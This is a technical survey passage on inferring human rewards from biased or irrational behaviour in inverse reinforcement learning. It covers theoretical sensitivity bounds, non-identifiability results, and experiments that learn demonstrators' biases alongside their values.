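Giving participants a task partly solves the problem, because experimenters can compare the inferred reward with the assigned one. Hong and colleagues knew that their ten players were supposed to land on the pad, and Ghosal and colleagues had told their participants which colours to value. But a participant may also want to finish quickly or try something amusing, and this would look like an error in the results. Biases in a game with difficult controls, such as misjudging gravity, are also mostly failures of skill. They are easier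 to recognise than biases in decisions about smoking or saving, where nobody assigned the goal and the same behaviour could be a mistake or what the person wants.

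## What can theory guarantee when the model is slightly wrong?

An experiment with biased demonstrators covers only the biases that the experimenter simulated or the participants happened to have. A theorem can cover every bias at once, so we could use one to determine whether a nearly correct demonstrator model is good enough. Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude the reward functions that cause the large errors in Skalse and Abate's result.

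### A bias aimed at the data

In their theorems, as in their experiments, Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the person takes action a with probability p(a) and the model predicts q(a), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence is how far the model's average log-probability for the person's actions falls short of what a perfect model would achieve. If a person takes one of two options 62 percent of the time and the model predicts 73 percent, the divergence is 0.028. If the person ever does something to which the model gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

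Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, a small error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any demonstrator model, any record of behaviour and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and under every reward function. Yet the squared error of the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible error. The theorem also requires every recorded action to be the one with the highest probability density for that person, so the record does not look like a fluke.

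The proof constructs the person from the record by drawing a very narrow interval around each observed action. If the person's true reward is one particular reward far from the learner's estimate, they strongly favour actions in these intervals. Under any other true reward, they behave exactly as the model predicts. The intervals are so narrow that they hold little probability in total, which keeps the divergence small. A longer record needs narrower intervals, but the construction still works.

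Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a single number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ), so high numbers give the most reward if θ is near 1 and low numbers do if θ is near 0. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The real person follows this model unless their θ is below 0.001, in which case they are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in one tiny interval. Suppose the interval is centred on 0.99 and is a trillionth wide. (Hong and colleagues centre it on 1, but their formula gives that number a reward of 0 for every θ below 1.) A person with θ near 0 then picks a number in the interval only 0.06 percent of the time, and the divergence is about 0.012. If the learner sees the choice 0.99, it infers that θ is near 1, although the choice is hundreds of millions of times more likely to come from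 someone with θ near 0.

This is the same device as the gap around 0.5 in Owhadi and colleagues' work on Bayesian brittleness, and it has the same weakness. The interval has the highest density but almost none of the probability, so the person makes the misleading choice only about once in 1,700 choices, and the learner has to record it to twelve decimal places. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice. It also has no counterpart in a choice between a and b, because there is no narrow interval in which to hide a bias.

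### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem gives the good news. If θ\* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ is the learner's estimate, then

expected squared error of θ̃ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The average covers only the states the person visits and the person's true reward. A model can therefore be badly wrong about people with other values without weakening the guarantee.

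The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. It can therefore have only one peak and no flat stretches.

With a long record, the learner picks the parameter at which the model gives the person's actions the highest average log-probability. As the parameter varies, this average curves downward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, so its value at θ\* is below the peak by at least (c/2) times the squared error. The peak can't be higher than a perfect model's average log-probability, and the value at θ\* is below that by exactly the KL divergence. So (c/2) times the squared error is at most the KL divergence, which is the theorem. Hong and colleagues require log-concavity of both the person's behaviour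 and the learner's model, but this argument uses it only for the model.

The choice between a and b shows how much depends on c. In the earlier example, a is worth 1 more than b to a person who has a bias of 0.5 towards b. If the learner assumes a β of 1, the squared error is 0.25 and the divergence is 0.028. The curvature is P(a) × P(b), and its smallest value depends on how large a difference in value the learner considers possible.

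| Differences the learner allows | c | Guaranteed limit on the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.197 | 0.28 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.045 | 1.2 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | 8.4 |
| Any size | 0 | None |

The guarantee is almost exact in the first row but weakens in lower rows because people with very strong preferences behave almost alike. Someone who values a at 4 more than the alternative and someone who values it at 5 more will both choose a nearly every time, so a small error in the predicted frequency could correspond to a large error in the reward. The theorem therefore requires a limit on the size of rewards even in the simplest case.

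Hong and colleagues describe a less obvious failure of log-concavity, on a 3-by-3 grid where moving up from the centre is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing the person move up is then evidence for both low and high values of θ, so the likelihood has two peaks. They argue that many natural biases still satisfy log-concavity, but they do not characterise which ones do.

They also bound the KL divergence for two particular biases, under maximum causal entropy with β = 1. Let n be the number of actions and R the largest reward. If the person has false beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, the divergence is at most

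2nR / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where Δ is the largest total difference, for any action, between the probabilities of the next state that the person believes and those that the learner assumes. If instead the person discounts by γ\* and the learner assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2nR / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ\*) ] × |γ − γ\*|

Both bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but their constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed γ of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the second bound is 500. By comparison, a person who always takes an action to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million has a divergence of about 14. The bounds therefore show that a small enough bias is harmless, but not that any realistic bias is small enough.

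### How far apart are two reward functions?

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by Euclidean distance, the measure Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying a reward function by 100 can move it far from the original by this measure, but it leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Conversely, multiplying a reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

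They use the STARC distance instead. Two kinds of change to a reward function leave its ordering of policies the same: *potential shaping* (adding γh(s′) − h(s)) and *redistribution* (moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its expected reward the same). Of all the reward functions that differ from a given one only by these changes, the one with the smallest Euclidean length can be called its core. Dividing the core by its length removes the effect of scale. The STARC distance between two reward functions is half the Euclidean distance between their rescaled cores.

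This is the sine of half the angle between the two cores. It is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.71 if the cores are at right angles. If one of the reward functions gives all policies the same value, its distance from any other is 0.5. Skalse and Abate defend the measure with a result about regret, here expressed as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Worst-case regret is guaranteed to be low when the STARC distance is small and high when it is large. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

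With this distance, they can say exactly which errors a Boltzmann model tolerates. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a STARC distance of ε from the true one only if the person always behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a slightly different reward. In the corrected result in Skalse and Abate's longer paper, this different reward can differ from the true one by about 2ε times the length of the core, not counting changes that do not affect the policy ordering. An error in β always passes this test, because it only rescales the reward. A bias that grows and shrinks with the stakes can pass it too. A fixed bonus for option b fails, because even a small bonus can outweigh a slight preference for option a.

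### People who are nearly indifferent

The same problem affects every demonstrator model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Skalse and Abate proved that no such model is robust to small perturbations, meaning that the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can be as large as 1 however close the predicted action probabilities are to the actual ones.

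Suppose that option a is worth 0.001 more than option b and that β = 1. The person then chooses a over b 50.025 percent of the time. A bias that lowers this figure to 49.975 percent is far too small to detect in most records, but it leads the learner to infer that b is worth 0.001 more than a, which exactly reverses the true ordering of policies.

A system that acts on this mistake reduces the person's reward by only 0.001 per choice in absolute terms. The result sounds worse because STARC divides by the size of the reward. But we can only conclude that the loss is small if we know β. A person with β = 0.001 for whom a is worth a full unit more would behave in exactly the same way, and would lose a thousand times as much from the mistake.

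Excluding reward functions with very small cores helps avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate show that a minimum on the overall size of the reward is not enough, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as we like without adding anything to its core. Suppose the environment is finite and the cores of all the reward functions under consideration, including the true one, have lengths between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. A standard fact about continuous functions on closed and bounded sets then implies that, under the Boltzmann model, the STARC error shrinks to zero as the perturbation does. So perturbations are a serious threat only if the person may be nearly indifferent between all policies, or if rewards may be arbitrarily large.

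### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs

An analyst can rarely be sure of the right discount factor. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee that the inferred reward will be nearly correct.

The reason is that potential shaping is invisible in behaviour only at the discount factor that appears in its formula. Suppose the learner assumes γ₁ and the person's real discount factor is γ₂. For any number k, the learner can add k(γ₁h(s′) − h(s)) to a reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. We can rewrite this addition as

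k(γ₁h(s′) − h(s)) = k(γ₂h(s′) − h(s)) + k(γ₁ − γ₂)h(s′)

At γ₂, the first term on the right is potential shaping and has no effect. The second term acts as an ordinary reward for reaching states where h is high, and it grows without limit as k grows, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

For example, suppose a commuter can go straight home or stop at a cafe on the way. Any reward function for this commuter can be altered by adding 95 for going to the cafe and subtracting 100 for the trip from the cafe to home. At a discount factor of 0.95 the two changes cancel, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so a learner that assumes 0.95 can't distinguish the altered reward function from the original. If it returns the altered one, and a system then plans with the correct factor of 0.94, the system will overrate the cafe by 95 − 0.94 × 100 = 1. With changes ten times as large, it will overrate the cafe by 10.

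Skalse and Abate proved that this happens for any two different discount factors, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The result covers all three standard models and any other model that is invariant to potential shaping. No guarantee below a STARC distance of 0.5 is possible, which they describe as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards. In their formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, but the description is fair because k can be large and of either sign, so the angle can come as close to 90 degrees as we like, or exceed it.

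The theorem holds whether we judge the inferred reward by the person's discount factor, the assumed one, or some third value. If we judge by the person's factor, the error comes from the learner, which may return a reward function with a large invisible component, as in the cafe example. A learner biased towards small rewards would avoid this. If we judge by the assumed factor, the error comes from the person's true reward, which may have a large component that matters at the assumed factor but has no effect on their behaviour at their own, so no learner can recover it.

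Errors about the environment have the same effect, because reward can be redistributed between the states an action might lead to. Suppose the learner assumes that an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding k to the reward when it leads to the first state and subtracting k when it leads to the second doesn't change the expected reward under that assumption. But if the real chances are 51 and 49 percent, the expected reward changes by 0.02k, which again has no limit because k can be any size. The theorem requires an error about only one action in one state.

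In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the floor of a grid is slippery, so an attempted step to the right moves the person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right, and another gives −1 for a straight movement to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both give an expected reward of 1 for an attempted step to the right. If movements to the left have the opposite rewards, the two functions produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first makes the person go right and the second makes them go left.

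These results are compatible with the bounds that Hong and colleagues proved for short-sightedness and false beliefs. Those bounds limit how much a bias changes behaviour when the reward stays the same, while Skalse and Abate ask how much the reward can change when the behaviour stays the same. To show that a small change in behaviour implies a small change in reward, we need Hong and colleagues' second theorem, which requires a positive c. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood is completely flat in the directions of potential shaping. If the learner allows rewards that differ by potential shaping, c is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

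### Which theorems apply to real people?

Apart from the choice of distance, Skalse and Abate make two criticisms of Hong and colleagues. The first is that the analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. The second is that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition, and Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds.

Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They deliberately set aside the problem of multiple solutions as separate from sensitivity to the model, and suggest that future work treat the two together. They also warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could give catastrophically bad results without the user knowing. Later work does not always reflect the balance of their findings. For example, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites them, alongside Skalse and Abate, only as evidence that reward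 inference can be highly brittle.

Euclidean distance is more defensible than the criticism suggests. If an inferred reward function is never wrong by more than e per step, then in any environment, a system that optimizes it loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in total compared with the best policy. STARC has no such guarantee, because it compares policies in one environment at one discount factor. However, Hong and colleagues measure distance between reward *parameters*, such as the position of a landing pad, and they acknowledge that a small change in a parameter might not mean a small change in the reward.

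How reasonable it is to assume a single best reward depends on how much the learner already knows. Hong and colleagues' grids have 32 squares and five actions, so a reward function that can assign any number to each combination of state, action and next state has 5,120 free numbers. Its core has only 128 dimensions, and behaviour at a known β determines only the core, so nearly all of the reward function remains undetermined. But the learner in these grids had only one unknown number, the value of the goal. It could not add a bonus for entering a square and a matching penalty for leaving it, so the examples that prove Skalse and Abate's theorems do not arise.

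Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness covers the worst case, so one pair of reward functions is enough to make a model non-robust, even if the model works well for nearly all others. They point out that their framework can also handle a prior. For example, the true reward might have a 99 percent probability of lying in some set, such as a set of simple reward functions. If the model is robust on that set, and the learner chooses from the set whenever a reward function in it fits the data, then the inferred reward is close to the true one with a probability of at least 99 percent.

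The commuter's choice shows how much a prior can exclude. If going straight home is worth 0, let the rewards for going to the cafe and for leaving it have independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 1. From a very long record, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can infer the detour's total value at that discount factor, but not how the value divides between the two steps. That division depends on k, which has a standard deviation of about 0.73. Changing the discount factor to 0.94 therefore changes the detour's value by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of only 0.007. Bonuses of 95 and penalties of 100 are still possible, but the prior gives them practically no weight.

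In general, reversing a preference of a given size takes larger and larger rewards as the two discount factors get closer. If rewards cannot exceed a fixed size and their cores cannot fall below one, the STARC error in a finite environment shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does. The theorem about discounting therefore depends on allowing unlimited rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but add that this is not straightforward because the true reward must also satisfy the restriction.

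Economists have long used restrictions of this kind. They often fix the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, at zero in every state, which selects one reward function from each family related by potential shaping. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method to other conditions, such as a known average reward in each state. If the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the method still returns a single answer, but it may not be the person's real reward. The restriction itself can also be false, for example if doing nothing is pleasant in some states and unpleasant in others.

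The restriction affects which policy looks best only when the environment or the discount factor changes, but economists often infer preferences to predict the effects of a change. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that estimated what people wanted from cars under a very high tax on new ones, then predicted what they would do under lower taxes, for which there was little historical evidence. A false restriction could distort such a prediction even if the model fits past behaviour perfectly.

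Even with sensible restrictions, proportional errors can be large. Suppose someone discounts by 0.98 per step and the learner assumes 0.99. The person gives a payoff 100 steps away a weight of 0.13, but the learner assigns it 0.37. If the person gives up something now for that payoff, the learner will underestimate the payoff by a factor of about 2.8. This example requires no adversarial construction or enormous rewards. The bound for short-sightedness allows errors this large because its constant grows rapidly as the discount factors approach 1. For tasks with distant consequences, knowing that the error is proportional rather than unlimited may not be very reassuring.

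### People who do not discount exponentially

These theorems about discount factors all assume that the person discounts exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Extensive evidence indicates that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) studied what a learner can infer from the behaviour of people who discount this way when its model of them is exactly right.

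In their example, someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two stages, they can go home instead for a reward of 0. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every situation.

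A demonstrator model must therefore specify how the person handles these changes of mind. A *resolute* person follows the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership intending to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person foresees this change of mind and doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate define a noisy, Boltzmann-like version of each, and under exponential discounting all three reduce to ordinary Boltzmann rationality.

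Suppose the learner knows that the person is naive and knows their discount function and β. A second reward function still fits their behaviour just as well. It assigns 1 to owning the membership, −1 to exercising, and 0 to the benefits of exercise. Buying the membership is still worth 1 at the start, but now because the person likes owning it, and exercising is still worth −1 when the time comes. Every choice has the same value to the person under both reward functions, so every action has the same probability, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

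A system acting for this person might reasonably ignore their changes of mind and discount exponentially, say by a factor of 0.95 per step. Under the first reward function, buying the membership and exercising is then worth about 10.9, and the system should get the person to the gym. Under the second, it should buy the membership and leave them at home.

Skalse and Abate proved that this ambiguity arises in almost all environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. For all three kinds of person, any reward function in these environments has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the current one, which is one half in the gym example.

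This result concerns partial identifiability, since the demonstrator model contains no error. Skalse and Abate leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to future work. As with potential shaping, a prior or a restriction on rewards could favour one explanation over the other. But in the gym example, both sets of rewards are modest in size and describe familiar kinds of people, so a general preference for small or simple rewards would not justify choosing one set over the other.

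## Can the human's rationality be learned along with the values?

Even an analyst who knows exactly how the gym-goer plans can't tell whether that person values fitness or just likes owning a membership, and usually the analyst doesn't know how the person plans either. One response is to learn the demonstrator model and the reward together from the same behaviour, by looking for the pair that fits it best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine the right pair. Any method that learns both needs a further assumption, though this can be weaker than Boltzmann rationality.

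### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer has the best possible data and knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The task is to split this policy into a reward function and a demonstrator model, which they call a planner.

A person who always chooses a over b may be rational and value a more. They may be anti-rational, always doing the worst thing by their own standards, and value b more. Or they may choose a out of fixed habit and not care about either option. The same three explanations exist for any policy. For the rational one, we can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and assume that they maximise immediate reward. For the anti-rational one, we reverse the sign of this reward and assume that they minimise it. For the habit, we assume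 a planner that produces the observed policy under every reward function, so the observer can't rule out any of them.

These explanations make identical predictions in every environment, so watching the person in more environments does not help distinguish them, although it can resolve the ordinary ambiguity between rewards.

A system that acts under this much ignorance can do badly. If the rewards for a and b can be anything from −1 to 1, it can lose up to 2 on one choice. In the worst case, a system that chooses at random loses 1 on average, and a system that favours either option loses more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

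### Why simplicity does not settle it

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A little extra code can compute the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward, and a little more can build each of the three artificial pairs above from that policy. Each artificial pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so the person's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

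Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem, because the habit explanation takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails too, because the habit explanation has the simplest possible reward and the other two explanations have very simple planners.

This argument has a gap, because a "slightly longer" program can be much less probable. A standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so a pair that is ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. If the pair that we would consider correct were the shortest, the prior could strongly favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, reasoning that a sensible pair has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation, and that behaviour does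 not contain this information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to count this effect, known as anchoring, as a bias and specify why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, both between cultures and within them.

The conjecture could be false. If the brain represents goals in one place and plans towards them imperfectly in another, the division between goals and biases may be part of the shortest account of how the person acts. Physics also has artificial explanations, such as a "law" that just lists every event in the history of the universe, but physicists still find better ones.

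Simplicity is still a poor guide to whether a reward or its opposite is correct. If "maximise" and "minimise" are equally short in some programming language, neither has an advantage. If one is ten bits shorter, the choice of language determines what the analyst concludes about the person.

### How much does the analyst have to assume?

The choice between a and b gives an idea of how strong the extra assumption must be. Suppose that the person has either β = 1 or β = −1, where a negative β means that they usually choose the option they value less. The analyst gives β = 1 a prior probability of r and still considers hypotheses A and B equally likely. After seven choices of a in ten,

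P(A) = 0.982 · r + 0.018 · (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, P(A) is 0.5, as if the analyst had seen nothing. With r = 0.9, it is 0.89. As the record grows, P(A) approaches r. The analyst's confidence that the person values a can therefore never exceed r, the analyst's initial confidence that the person tends to choose what they value.

Other behaviour can supply this confidence. Suppose the analyst already knows that the person values c at 1 more than d, and sees them choose c seven times out of ten. If r starts at 0.5, these choices raise it to 0.982 and P(A) to 0.965. Ten choices with a known reward therefore nearly rule out anti-rationality, provided that the person chooses between a and b in the same way as between c and d.

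A bias that affects only the choice between a and b is harder to deal with. If the person takes a 70 percent of the time in a very long record, and β is 1, then the difference in value plus any bonus that a gets from habit or position must be log(7/3), or about 0.85. The analyst can't tell from the record how this total divides between the two. Suppose both have normal priors centred on zero, and the difference in value has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a is worth more is then 0.94 if the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.73 if it is 1, and 0.58 if it is 2. The analyst therefore needs grounds for thinking that biases are usually smaller than preferences, but doesn't need to know what the bias is.

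### Where could the extra knowledge come from?

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. The two authors call these *normative assumptions*.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many of these assumptions a machine would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would let an algorithm use psychology papers and fiction as evidence about what people want, and learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a matter of taste. A more intelligent algorithm would not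 solve this problem, because the categories are not well defined.

A comment on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a smoker approves of quitting but keeps smoking, the mismatch is evidence of a bias, which the smoking alone would not be. This works if the same preferences underlie both behaviour and approval and only the biases differ. However, approval has its own biases, such as a wish to appear responsible, so the analyst still has to decide whether to trust the behaviour or the approval.

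Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want the money, if she judges by her cards and expects to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, if she judges by his confidence and expects to lose. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which estimate she used, as long as the variables meant what their names suggest. With a brain, we would first have to work out what its parts represent.

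### Learning biases across many tasks

Shah and colleagues tested how well a neural network could learn a person's way of planning. To avoid the artificial explanations, they assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. To rule out anti-rationality, one version of their method also assumes that the person's reward is known in some of the tasks, and the other assumes that the person is close to optimal. Fitting β to calibration data is a simple case of the first version.

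The tasks were 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. The six basic simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, for twelve in total.

The researchers gave the learner the demonstrator's complete policy on 8,000 grids. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 of the grids to plan like the demonstrator. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards for the other 1,000 until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. For comparison,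 they also inferred rewards with networks trained to imitate only optimal or only Boltzmann-rational agents.

The table gives the reward that an optimal planner earns by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The exact planner in the last row computes values by repeated Bellman updates instead of with a neural network, and models a nearly optimal demonstrator.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
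|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner, starting from optimality | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learn the planner, no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

When some rewards were known, learning the planner improved the average by almost ten percentage points over assuming Boltzmann rationality. But most of this improvement came from learning whether the demonstrator was noisy. An analyst who knew only that, and chose between the two standard assumptions accordingly, would have averaged 85.7%. Learning the planner beat this by about four points when some rewards were known and by less than one point when none were.

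The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without the starting point at optimality, the method inferred nearly worthless rewards. It scored 2.6 for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on behaviour. Yet it was the best method at predicting what the demonstrators would do on new grids. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly, compared with 64 percent for the same method with the starting point. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that a jointly learned reward is right.

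Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's errors outweigh the benefit of learning biases. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner earned 98.1 percent and the network trained with known rewards earned 86.9 percent. However, the exact planner did worse than this network for five of the six noisy demonstrators, and earned only 8.7 percent for the Boltzmann-rational one. Their conclusion is therefore convincing for demonstrators without noise, but they did not test an exact planner with a suitable β on the noisy ones.

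Shah and colleagues also have doubts about their assumptions. Real people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks, so learning how someone plans a route may be little help in working out how they plan their savings. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each provided far more data than a person could. Shah and colleagues recommend using known human biases as a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a fixed model. This seems sensible because getting only the type of bias right is often enough.

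### Accurate beliefs

If someone heads for a place, they may like it or they may overestimate their chance of getting there. Wei and colleagues separate the two with a prior on the person's beliefs about the environment:

prior ∝ exp( λ · Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a) )

P̂ is the probability that the person is assumed to assign to the next state, and the sum runs over all the recorded moves. Beliefs that predict what happened get more weight, and λ sets how much more. The rest of the model is maximum causal entropy, so the modeled person plans well given their beliefs.

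In their example, an expert crosses a 5-by-5 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, which holds the only reward. With λ = 0.001, the method inferred that the expert believed it could move diagonally towards the goal, which the grid does not allow, and it assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, it inferred fewer impossible moves and assigned the high rewards to squares closer to the goal.

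The inference now depends on the assumption that the person's beliefs are accurate, at least about the places they visit. This expert's beliefs were accurate, so the test favoured a large λ. If the diner walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed, a method with a large λ would attribute the detour to something pleasant along the way. Wei and colleagues say that the prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent" and leave the choice of a prior for biased people to future work.

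### Competitive games

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) infer rewards and rationality together in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. They study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player responds to the other's strategy Boltzmann-rationally, with the same β. The payoff for each combination of actions is a weighted sum of known features, and they aim to infer both the weights and β.

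As in the one-person case, behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward. Virk and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the weights in advance. Their method estimates the product from how often the players choose each action, then uses the fixed size to separate it into weights and β. This works only if the features are informative enough and the players don't choose all actions equally often.

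They tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, 10,000 observations, a true β of 0.5 and weights of length 1. Its average error in the weights was 0.12. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct β, 0.50 when given β = 1 and 1.04 when given β = 0.25. The last two errors are almost exactly what rescaling alone would produce.

The new method therefore requires knowing the size of the reward instead of β, and in this experiment the assumed size was correct. In another test, Virk and colleagues made the assumed size wrong by factors of up to ten. The method still recovered the relative importance of the features, but its estimate of β was wrong in proportion. We could reasonably assume a size if, for example, we knew how much money was at stake and how much the players cared about it. The method doesn't help with systematic bias, because it assumes that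 both players respond to the payoffs without bias.

### A limit on each person's mistakes

An analyst who doesn't know which biases people have may still be willing to say how much worse those biases make their choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), starts from a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, and needs no formula for how people make mistakes. The method finds all the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within that demonstrator's limit.

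For example, suppose the rewards for a and b are non-negative and add up to 1, and a person chooses a in 70 percent of cases. If a is worth more by d, this person loses 0.3d per choice on average, and if b is worth more by d, they lose 0.7d. If the average loss is limited to 0.2, a can be worth up to 0.67 more than b, or b up to 0.29 more than a. The set also contains the reward function under which both are equally good, since a constant reward fits any behaviour.

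From the set, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline, such as a policy of choosing at random. In the example, this selects the reward under which a is worth 0.67 more. The limit restricted the size of the difference, but its direction came from the assumption that the person does better than chance.

Their main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could act as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while with a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum-entropy method treats common behaviour as good behaviour, and most demonstrators ignored any given portal.

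They also trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. When trained on all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct solution over one with at most one error about 75 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 percent, worse than guessing.

In both experiments, the demonstrators made mistakes in different places, so one person's competence could make up for another's ignorance. A bias that everyone shares, such as short-sightedness, would not cancel out. The method also depends on the declared limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, which adding demonstrators will not bring back, while one that is too generous rules out little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous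 ones and tightening them while checking performance on a validation set, which requires someone to know what good performance is.

### Learners who eventually get it right

Someone who is still learning should make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer under two versions of this assumption.

The weaker version assumes that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best, but in general nothing more. A person who always takes action *a* satisfies this assumption whether *a* is much better than *b* or the two are equally good. This may be enough for an observer who only wants to act well. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who always copies the person's previous action loses at most 1 more in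 total than the person does. But knowing only the best action is not enough if that action later becomes unavailable and the observer has to choose among the rest.

Under the stronger version, the person is Boltzmann-rational with a β known to the observer, and the person's estimates of the rewards converge to the true ones. The person then keeps taking every action from time to time, so the observer can recover all the rewards, up to a constant, by dividing the logarithms of the action frequencies by β. If the person learns fast enough, the average error in the observer's estimates shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. Learning is slower if the person rarely takes some of the actions.

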